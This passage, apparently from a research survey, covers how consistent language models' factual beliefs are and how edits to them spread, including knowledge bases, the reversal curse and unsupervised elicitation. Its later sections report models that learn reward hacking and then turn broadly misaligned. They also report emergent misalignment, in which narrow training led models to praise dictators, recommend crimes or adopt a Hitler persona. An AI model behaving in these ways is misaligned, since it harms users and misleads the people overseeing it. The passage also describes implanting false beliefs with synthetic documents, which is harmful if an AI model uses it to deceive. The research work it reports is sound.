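Other researchers have tried to record as much of a model's knowledge as they can. They build the *GPTKB* databases by asking a model for facts about one subject, then about everything named in the answers, and so on. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) started from the engineer Vannevar Bush and collected 100 million claims about 6.1 million entities from GPT-4.1, at a cost of $14,136. An automatic check against web pages rated 75.5 per cent of a sample true, 5.0 per cent plausible and 19.5 per cent false.

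*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, August 2026) describes a successor, GPTKB 2.0, with 38.4 million claims from GPT-5.1. Human judges rated 94.5 per cent of 200 claims true, and an automatic judge rated 92.8 per cent of 1,000 true. Much of the apparent improvement may come from the short descriptions that accompany each entity in the new version. The share that the automatic judge rated true fell to 80.0 per cent when it couldn't see the description of a claim's subject.

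*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Mining the Mind*) audited the GPT-4.1 claims. It measured particular kinds of inconsistency rather than an overall rate of contradiction. For example, more than 4,000 family relations linked a fictional character to a real person, such as a character in the musical *Hamilton* whose wife was the historical person.

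Some inconsistencies come from the extraction rather than the model. Ghosh and colleagues found that the software had merged "founder" with "founder of", which made it look as if companies had founded people. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 eurozone members instead of 21, partly because it sometimes treats a country and its government as separate entities. A rule about the number of members would show that the list is wrong, but not which entries are wrong or why.

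These databases look highly connected. Entities in GPTKB 2.0 have an average of 15.8 links to other entities. But the crawl started from Vannevar Bush and found every other entity by following links, so it could not find entities with no path from him.

A link between entities is also different from a link in a constraint graph. The claims that Budapest is in Hungary and that Hungary is in the European Union both mention Hungary, but either could be false without affecting whether the other is true. Counting links between entities therefore overstates how much we can learn about the rest by checking one claim.

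### Missing links and ignored links

Two of a model's beliefs can fail to constrain each other because the facts are unrelated, like the birthdays of two strangers, or because the facts are related but the model doesn't use the connection.

If Ann's spouse is Bob, then Bob's spouse is Ann, but Ghosh and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of GPT-4.1's spouse claims appeared in both directions. When they asked the model directly about 100 of the missing reverse claims, it gave the correct spouse 9 per cent of the time, gave no answer 13 per cent of the time, and otherwise named someone else. Gaps in the crawl therefore don't explain most of the missing claims. The finding resembles the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn that B is A.

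A model's answers should also agree across languages, because translating a question doesn't change its answer. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions about the same facts in 12 languages.

| | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nine widely used languages | 46.7% | 54.2% |
| Average accuracy, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili | 37.5% | 42.3% |
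| Facts right in all 12 languages | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| Facts wrong in all 12 languages | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Facts right in some languages only | 96.8% | 93.0% |

The languages are not completely separate. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, OLMo would have answered about 0.006 per cent of facts correctly in all 12 languages, and Qwen about 0.03 per cent. The actual shares are more than a hundred times higher, although easy questions would account for some of the difference.

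Both models are small, but larger ones have the same problem. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compared the answers of Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick across languages. The average distance between two languages was 0.13 for capital cities and 0.41 for people's occupations, where 0 means that both languages produce the same mix of answers. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that consistency also depends on language family and script.

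*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that better models still give inconsistent answers across languages, but on harder questions. It adds that some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between runs, which is greater in languages with less training text. An auditor therefore has to repeat each question in the same language before attributing a difference to the language.

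In many cases, the model seems to have the fact but fails to retrieve it. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) finds that adding the subject's English name to a question in another language substantially improves accuracy and consistency. This suggests that the model hadn't connected the name in that language to the fact it already had.

Some improvements also appear in only one answer format. Von Rad and colleagues trained Qwen to give matching answers across languages. Its accuracy rose by more than five points on their multiple-choice questions but hardly changed on a separate test with free-form answers. The two tests cover different questions, so format may not explain the whole difference.

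Ghosh and colleagues found hints that GPT-4.1's claims form separate language groups, even though the prompts were in English. Only 22.6 per cent of paths that led from an English-language entity to one in another language returned to English. For Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, the figure was below 10 per cent. These paths connect entities, so they suggest components in the constraint graph but don't establish them.

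A link that the model ignores is easier to deal with than a missing one, because a program can apply a rule that the model doesn't use. Checking one marriage can then correct both spouses' entries, and checking one fact can correct 12 translations.

### Fragmented belief

Philosophers have described similar gaps in human minds. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled believing that a street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He suggested that his beliefs were divided into fragments and that different fragments guided him in different situations, so he never put all three beliefs together.

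Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed the idea by describing what information a person can use for each purpose. Someone may be unable to think of an English word ending in "mt" but recognise immediately that "dreamt" is one. Similarly, GPT-4.1 can recall a marriage when asked about one spouse but fail to when asked about the other.

Kassner and colleagues give an example of a language model answering that oxygen is colourless, that oxygen is blue, that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. If the answer about plants is right, at least two of the three answers about colour must be wrong.

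Fragmentation makes it harder to correct a model's errors using its other beliefs, because fixing an answer in one fragment may leave the others unchanged. But it also makes errors easier to detect. If a model gives different capitals for a country in Spanish and Korean, an auditor knows that at least one answer is wrong, but the audit would miss the error if the model gave the same wrong answer in every language.

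### Which statements go unchecked

If a rule has no exceptions, every violation includes at least one wrong answer, so 40 violations with no statements in common mean at least 40 wrong answers. Finding no violations doesn't limit how many answers could be wrong, because wrong answers can be consistent with each other, as when a model shifts every date in a dynasty by a century.

An auditor can find out how much an audit covers by counting the components of the constraint graph, after merging paraphrases and translations of the same claim. Merging is error-prone even with good software. In samples from GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues found that 9 of 100 merges between different names were wrong, and 5 of 100 entities still had a duplicate. A wrong merge can join two components that should be separate, and a missed duplicate can split a component.

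The auditor next links the claims by rules, not by shared entities. The auditor then picks a claim, follows its links as far as they go, and marks every claim reached as one component. Repeating this from each unmarked claim gives the total number of components. If some rules are unreliable, repeating the process without those rules shows which components depend on them.

A second count can include only the links that the model uses. For 1,000 couples, there are 2,000 claims of the form "A's spouse is B". Symmetry joins each couple's two claims into one component, giving 1,000 in total, but if the model ignores symmetry, the second count is 2,000. With one anchor per component, applying symmetry outside the model would therefore halve the number of checks.

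A consistency audit can't test a claim that isn't connected to any other, an implication whose condition the model rejects, or a belief that nobody asked about. The largest gap may be among claims that end in a date, a number or a piece of text instead of another entity, which make up 59 per cent of GPTKB 2.0. Some rules apply to these claims, for example that nobody dies before being born. But a date of birth that is wrong by three years will usually satisfy all of them, so someone would have to look it up.

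## Experiments that change one belief and watch the others

A consistency audit shows whether a model's answers fit together, but not whether one answer depends on another. Researchers can test this by changing one belief and asking about others. If the model's beliefs depend on one another, those that follow from the changed belief should change too, and the rest should stay the same.

Changing one belief and checking the others is the closest experimental test of whether a correction spreads. The correction can fail by stopping at the altered statement or by spreading to unrelated ones.

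### Teaching a model that vipers are vertebrates

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues corrected mistakes in small models with about 100 million parameters. They took a statement a model had judged wrongly, such as "A viper is a vertebrate", and trained the model a little further until it got that statement right. Then they asked the model about a statement that follows from it, such as "A viper has a brain".

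Correction with the paper's own method raised the model's accuracy on the second statement from 58.3 to 75.5 per cent, a net repair of about two fifths of the errors that it should have repaired.

The models were much worse at using such rules backwards. A model that denies a viper has a brain should also deny that a viper is a vertebrate. In tests without correction, the models followed this kind of rule only 16.5 per cent of the time.

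Hase and colleagues also changed each of 10,444 beliefs in turn and recorded which others changed with it. Each change altered about 180 other beliefs on average, and one change in twenty made at least 211 correct answers wrong. The researchers could see no reason why particular beliefs were connected.

Fewer than 2 per cent of all pairs were connected, but when changing A altered B and changing B altered C, changing A also altered C 67 per cent of the time. One possible explanation is that some answers were so close to the borderline that almost any further training flipped them, which would create many connections with no logical basis.

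### A new sibling for Prince

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether a model also makes the changes that should follow from an edit. Half of the edits are deliberately false, and one example gives the musician Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose supporting facts the model already knew.

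They tested three methods that edit a model's weights. *SUIT* (2025) later used the same benchmark to test two newer methods, AlphaEdit and its own, with 100 edits about well-known subjects.

| Question after the edit | GPT-2, three older methods | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Prince's sibling, using another of his names? | 87% or more | 100% | 100% |
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 27–39% | 21% | 26% |
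| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17–38% | 48% | 50% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | 14–39% | 0% | 0% |
| Who is Prince's mother? (This should not change.) | 34–39% | 60% | 50% |

The older and newer results use different sets of edits, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons down a column. An edit almost always works when the question uses another name for Prince, but often fails when the question describes him or starts from his sibling. The two newer methods' scores of zero are surprising, because the right answer to that question is the new name itself. If few questions of this kind passed the benchmark's filters, the zeros may overstate the problem.

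The benchmark can also make editing look better than it is. *PropMEND* (2025) finds that 31.9 per cent of the questions that test whether an edit spreads have an answer that appears word for word in the edit, so a model can get them right by copying.

The last row shows the opposite failure, in which a change can damage other facts about the same person even when it doesn't spread to the facts that depend on it. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds that some correct answers become wrong up to five links away from the edited fact, and that this long-range damage is more persistent in larger models. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations. If so, an edit spreads to facts the model represents similarly, which may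 not be the facts logically connected to the edited one.

Cohen and colleagues got much better results when they left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this beat weight editing by 29 points on average. With GPT-3, it scored between 78 and 90 per cent on the benchmark's three sets of edits. The models could therefore use many of the relations when the prompt stated the new fact.

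### Facts that work in only one direction

The reversal curse is the simplest case of a correction that doesn't spread. Berglund and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 by training models on statements of the form "A is B", then giving them B and asking for A. For example, a model that learns "the author of *The Glass Orchard* is Mira Holt" may be unable to say which book Mira Holt wrote.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that most language models learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. Training on "A is B" therefore rewards the model for predicting B after A, but not for predicting A after B.

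*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that training a simplified one-layer model on forward facts alone does not help it answer the reverse questions. The model stores forward and reverse facts in different blocks of a weight matrix, and this training leaves the reverse block at zero. As a result, the right answer to a reverse question gets the same score as every wrong one.

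Models released since 2023 can still have the problem. GPT-4.1, for example, has trouble reversing facts about marriages. Some other training methods reduce the problem, including masked diffusion, which trains a model to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text.

But a model that can answer in both directions may have learned two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several such training methods on four sets of reversal questions. For a fact linking A to B, the methods worked only when training explicitly made the model predict A as well as B. The models' activations also looked more like two separately stored facts than one fact that works in both directions.

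### Paris is a crab

A model does use some of the facts it knows to extend what it learns to new cases. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They trained a model on the animals for some places, presented as emblems in a novel, without mentioning continents, and then asked it about places they had left out. A model that has learned that Paris has a crab should give Munich a crab too, but only if it uses the fact that both are in Europe.

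Mehri and Schütze did this with 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The new labels spread well for some relations and poorly for others, even when the model could recall the original facts equally well. They call facts that support this kind of learning "active" and those that don't "inert".

The best predictor of how much the new labels spread was how accurately a simple probe could read the original relation from the model's activations before the new training. Within each model, the correlation between the two was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still at least 0.70 after controlling for how well the model recalled the facts, the number of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appeared in training text.

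The models' mistakes fit this explanation. If a model gave Munich the label "zebra", it was treating Munich as if it were in Asia. Answers inferred from the labels in this way were more often among the probe's top choices than among the model's own. The labels had spread through the groups in the activations, even where those groups were wrong.

This experiment resembles anchoring more closely than editing does, because labels for a few members of a group affect how the model treats the others. Each animal had at least four training examples, and the model filled in the rest. But the labels were new information, so the experiment shows which facts the model groups together, not whether it gets them wrong together.

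### Implanting a false belief with 40,000 documents

Richer training can make a single false fact spread much further. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, then had a language model turn the description into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks. They trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

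The facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply the model believed each one in three ways:

- whether it used the fact in related tasks and reasoning
- whether it kept the belief when told to doubt it or when another model argued against it
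- whether its activations for the fact resembled those for true statements.

One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see if it affected the model's answers on related topics, Slocum and colleagues asked for code for a smart oven, safety procedures for commercial bakeries and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget is several steps removed from the false fact, and the two are connected because hotter ovens wear out differently.

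Most of the implanted facts affected all three kinds of answer. The false law of gravity even influenced estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. By contrast, AlphaEdit often implanted one part or consequence of a fact without changing the others.

Putting the fact in the prompt also affected related answers, but the model often gave up the belief when challenged. Training on documents usually produced beliefs that survived such challenges, except for some of the most obvious falsehoods. The model that believed in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

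This spread came partly from the content of the training documents. They were based on descriptions that included each fact's background, supporting arguments and possible consequences, so the training covered much of the related material as well as the fact itself. Varied documents also produced better spread than paraphrases of the description.

### Which implanted facts a probe can still recognise

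Slocum and colleagues first applied ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge. These probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false, except when the implanted facts were the most obvious falsehoods.

They then tried a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and added 20 subjects that they had not implanted. They tested each subject with a probe trained on the other 59. The probes recognised most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

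The two results matter differently for anchoring because a checker has more chances to notice a belief that affects related answers. The coherence number from matrix completion quantifies this difference. It is high when a pattern is concentrated in a few places, and it equals n/k for a change that affects k of n statements equally. Among 1,000 statements, it is 1,000 for an edit that changes one answer and 20 for an implanted belief that changes 50. A checker needs 59 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 50 answers.

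The probe found a pattern across unrelated subjects. Knowing which facts were false in 59 subjects helped it find the false fact in the sixtieth, as anchoring requires. Because some of the implanted facts were true, it was harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising synthetic documents. But the probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. A model's natural mistakes may not share this feature, and the probe still missed the most plausible falsehoods.

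### Insecure code and bad advice

The effects of other training spread much too far. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, then asked them questions unrelated to code. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. They gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

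Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found it most clearly in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when they used secure code or the same insecure code presented as teaching material. The code alone therefore can't explain the change, and what the examples suggest about the person writing them also seems to matter.

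Training on data other than code can also have this effect. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance, and the model then gave a harmful answer to someone who asked how to make money quickly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17 to 35 per cent in experiments with four models and three sets of training data.

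The amount of spread is also fairly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models with many different settings and compared how often the new behaviour appeared inside and outside the subject of the training. After a standard transformation, the two rates lay close to a straight line, the same one for Qwen and Llama models. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers made the line less steep, so the models learned the behaviour within the subject but spread it less to other subjects.

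### Birds that nobody calls by those names any more

A change can spread even when the training data is harmless. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 American bird names from an 1838 book. All of these names are now out of use. The model took on a 19th-century persona on other subjects too. The effect was much weaker in models with publicly available weights.

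Researchers call such effects weird generalization, and they can occur without training. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler when its prompt contained about six facts that pointed to him. With 32 facts, its score for acceptable answers to unrelated questions fell to 20–30 per cent. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, but its score fell only to 70–80 per cent.

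A list of 208 old bird names suggests a 19th-century author much more strongly than one such name does. A model that represents the author can account for the whole list with a single change to that representation, which then affects what the model writes on every subject that author might write about. The persona account of truth directions is based on the same idea.

### One direction or several

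Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. He had the model read the same text after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, the sets of directions containing the main differences overlapped 657 times as much as they would by chance.

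Next, Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout harmful training. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, but removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

An important weakness of the experiment is that removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the model may have lost the ability to represent any reckless adviser. When Nadaf removed them after training, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared. All the results come from one model.

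Even so, the spread is easy to compare with that of a factual edit. The harmful training produced some misaligned answers on 58 of 83 groups of questions, at rates of up to nearly half. Those figures give a coherence number of about 2 out of a possible 83. But the questions were meant to reveal misalignment, so the number would be higher for a list that included ordinary facts.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports a similar result across 13 sets of training data. The combined shifts in behaviour had an effective dimension of only 1.63, and a single pattern accounted for 77.5 per cent of the variation.

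But the pattern varies with the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the directions that different training sets produce in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Training on different kinds of advice or chat gave similar directions, while training on code gave directions with little similarity to those. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

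The effect also depends on details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment is broad but uneven, and that a model's activations before the harmful training partly predict which questions the training will affect.

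### Why traits spread and facts usually don't

A model's character affects nearly everything it writes, whereas the name of Prince's sibling affects only a few answers. This difference explains most of the results. Training that changes a persona shifts a few broad factors, while training a model on a new fact often changes only that fact.

Given the exceptions, beliefs seem to have a few patterns that affect almost everything, an unknown number that affect groups of related facts, and very many that affect little beyond a single fact. Implanted beliefs spread to related reasoning when the training documents covered enough of the subject. Active facts passed on new labels to whole groups, such as the places on a continent. Traits also have more than one factor, since misalignment from code and misalignment from advice follow different directions.

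In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a belief can change a trait. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the task. Models that learn to do it can become broadly misaligned. They first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described it favourably, but they still became strongly misaligned after learning to do it. Adding an instruction to the prompt that made reward hacking acceptable during the later training did prevent the misalignment.

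The documents had changed what the models said about reward hacking, but not its existing association with bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny found that such documents can steer later training predictably when they add a new association, but not when they have to override an old one, as correcting a mistake usually requires.

### Changing a belief is different from checking it

These experiments all change the model, whereas an anchor only gives a checker information. A checker can apply a rule that the model ignores, such as the symmetry of marriage, so a check might settle related claims even where an edit fails.

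In emergent misalignment, harmful training creates the bad answers, so their appearing together doesn't show that an ordinary model's existing mistakes have a common cause. A few checks could still reveal that someone has trained a model badly. If 20 per cent of its answers are misaligned, a random sample of 14 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misaligned answer. If 6 per cent are misaligned, you would need about 50 for the same chance. But finding one would show only that the model has a problem, not which of its other answers are bad.

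Repairing a persona may be easier than finding its mistakes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, can reverse the misalignment. This correction spreads, but it does so because a single change had caused the bad behaviour.

Hase and colleagues ran a more direct test by correcting mistakes that their models had made without any tampering. With standard training methods, correcting one mistake changed accuracy on other questions by between −2.0 and +1.2 points across four datasets. Ten corrections in a row lowered it by 2.4 to 4.9 points on three of the four. Wrong answers were more likely to change than right ones, but they mostly changed to other wrong answers. These were small models from 2021, and each trial corrected at most ten mistakes, which were not chosen for what they might reveal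 about the models' other beliefs.

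## Trials that combine few labels with consistency

Correcting a model's mistakes one at a time does little to correct the others. Several groups have instead worked on hundreds or thousands of answers at once, looking for the most consistent set of labels. They sometimes add labels they know to be correct, though one of the most successful methods doesn't use any.

### From eight random labels to a full set

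Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Given a base model and a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, the method labels each claim true or false without an answer key.

It scores a set of labels partly by mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. The program hides one label, shows the model the other labelled claims in a prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. After doing this for every label, it adds up the logarithms:

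M = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The program also counts contradictions, C, such as a "true" label on two different answers to the same problem. The overall score is

U = αM − C

and Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

One of their examples has four claims. The first two are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that lying is more harmless than honesty. The other two make the same pair of comparisons between writing correct code and hacking its tests. Labels that favour honesty and correct code score well, because each is easy to guess from the others and none of them conflict. Labelling all four claims true would also make each label easy to guess, since the model only has to repeat the pattern, but it would produce two contradictions.

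The penalty for contradictions is small. At α = 50, one contradictory pair lowers the score about as much as a drop from 0.90 to 0.86 in the probability of a single label. Wen and colleagues found that the score alone left many contradictions, so the program also repairs them directly.

Nobody could score every possible set of labels for 2,560 claims, so the program searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to eight claims.
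2. It picks a claim and asks the model to label it, using the claims labelled so far as examples.
3. If the new label contradicts another, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

For example, at the start the program has a 61 per cent chance of keeping a label that lowers the score by 5, but after 1,000 steps the chance is about 2 per cent. The program can return to claims it has already labelled, so it can undo early mistakes.

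Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately even when Wen and colleagues made all eight random labels wrong, so the labels do not act as anchors. They mainly indicate what kind of task the model is doing, and the model's understanding of the words "true" and "false" determines which label is which. Contrast-consistent search leaves this undetermined.

The table shows accuracy on new examples after training or prompting Llama 3.1 models with each set of labels. The supplied labels came from individual annotators for Alpaca, a test of which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, and from an answer key for the other tasks.

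| Task | Supplied labels | Internal Coherence Maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which of two replies is better? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not reported |

People got only 60 per cent of the blog posts right, so the method brought out an ability that human labels would have obscured.

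### Whichever concept is most prominent

These results are evidence of structure within each task. If the model's judgments of 2,560 claims were unrelated, the labels on some claims wouldn't help it guess the others, and the search would have nothing to guide it. A few shared concepts, such as whether a piece of arithmetic is right, probably connect the judgments. But any other concept that applies to all the claims would also make the labels predictable.

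Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems. They counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one in each pair, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't favour poems that mention the sun.

A few labels might have helped a lot here. If the model could apply 1,024 rules, including the right one, and any two rules disagreed on half of the pairs, 15 random labels would usually be enough to pick out the right rule. The calculation is the same as for error patterns.

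Correcting mistakes within a concept is harder. Wen and colleagues compared their labels with equally accurate sets whose errors were placed at random, and the random errors did more damage. They suspect that their own labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If so, the remaining mistakes fit that understanding too, and comparing the model's answers with each other is unlikely to reveal them.

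### Simple methods that do nearly as well

Without examples, the base models had scored 48 per cent on the mathematics task and 60 per cent on TruthfulQA. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the rise to 77 and 91 per cent comes from making the task clear to the model rather than from correcting false beliefs.

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one point of the result with correctly labelled examples. On the mathematics task, accuracy was about 61 per cent with random labels and about 68 per cent with 16 correctly labelled examples. Bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims and is then asked again with those labels in the prompt, closed most of the remaining gap. Marking the model's most confident answer to a question as true and conflicting answers as false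 worked nearly as well for training on both tasks.

TruthfulQA has a further problem, because the consistency rule for that task groups answers that have the same label in the answer key. One question is about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and several of the listed answers are wrong. The rule requires these answers to be all true or all false, so if the model marks one as wrong, it gets the others right too. Some of the method's 91 per cent may therefore come from the answer key.

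Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. A few anchors would still be useful as a warning, since 30 random checks would usually reveal a fall of that size, but they wouldn't show which labels had gone wrong.

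### When another feature is easier to see than truth

The tests so far had favourable conditions that real problems may lack. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They replaced Internal Coherence Maximization with bootstrapping, which is much faster, and also tested several kinds of probe. They trained one probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, an example of easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on easy questions in the hope of better answers to hard ones.

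First, the researchers added misleading features. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem after reading that a professor had given one of the answers. The researchers picked the professor's answer at random, so it was no clue to which solution was right. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense usually changed it by less than 2.

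Misleading features also occur in real data. LIAR is a collection of statements by politicians and others, with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions combined many probes. Matching political leaning would be a serious failure for someone trying to find a model's false beliefs about politics, because the labels would look orderly but have little to do with the facts.

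Next, Canavan and colleagues varied the balance between true and false examples. This matters for anchoring because a good model is usually right, so an unchecked list of its answers contains few errors. When every solution in the training set was correct, contrast-consistent search and a related method did significantly worse than with a balanced set. Surprisingly, a set with only wrong solutions did not reduce performance.

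They then tested whether the methods could tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With training sets that were 99 or 100 per cent safe, only the probe trained on comparisons of numbers had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, which is high for labels from such a different subject, but only 0.67 on the 8B model. The two classes also differed in ways unrelated to safety. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

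The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give these opinions scores near the middle, because they have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues measured this by

½ Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores)

with equal weight on the two kinds of claim. The result is 50 per cent if both kinds have the same distribution of scores, and approaches 100 per cent if the opinions all sit together in the middle. Every method without access to the right labels scored below 60 per cent, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues add that bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

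A checker who used these scores to decide what to verify would waste checks on questions without answers. Worse, the model's confidence about those questions might spread to related factual claims.

### Adding labels from easier questions

Canavan and colleagues also tried to combine the strengths of labels and consistency. Their hybrid probe minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

a × (consistency loss on hard questions) + b × (error on labelled easy questions)

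The first part is the loss from contrast-consistent search. A direction for political leaning or agreement with a professor can satisfy this loss as well as a direction for truth can. The second part should rule out the directions that fail on the easy questions. Combining the two parts is close to sparse anchoring, with easy facts as the anchors and consistency used to extend the result to hard ones.

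Another version starts with 128 or 256 candidate probes and gives more weight to those that do well on the easy questions. The weight is proportional to e^(10(A − 0.5)), where A is the probe's AUROC on those questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one at chance level (0.5).

These combinations sometimes beat the other methods, but none was reliable across the three challenges. Their easy labels may not have tested the right thing, because a statement that one number is larger than another mentions no professor and has no political slant. A probe could classify all such statements correctly and still track the professor's opinion, rather than the truth, on questions where one is given. Ruling out such a probe would require labelled questions on which the professor is wrong.

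Two imperfect sources of guidance can also lead to the same mistake, or to a compromise between two mistakes. If one source overestimates a quantity by 3 and another by 1, every weighted average of them is too high, however much data there is. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a more general version of this. In its setting, when the original training data and the new labels are both biased, mixing them generally doesn't lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data. Anchors are different because someone has checked them, but they can still be a biased sample if they all come from easy questions.

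### A penalty for answers that take long to describe

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why consistency can improve accuracy. They measure how many bits it takes to describe a set of answers with a code based on a pretrained model. They treat this length as a regularizer, a penalty that discourages a learner from adopting a complicated explanation of a few examples.

They illustrate it with a question about sauces. Suppose 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35 per cent, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. But only 17.5 per cent of people put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Someone who guesses each answer separately will therefore pick mustard and ketchup, even though the most likely pair is mayonnaise on both.

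With N anchors, Qiu and colleagues choose the set of answers that maximises

(share of anchors answered correctly) − √((2L + 1.44 + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

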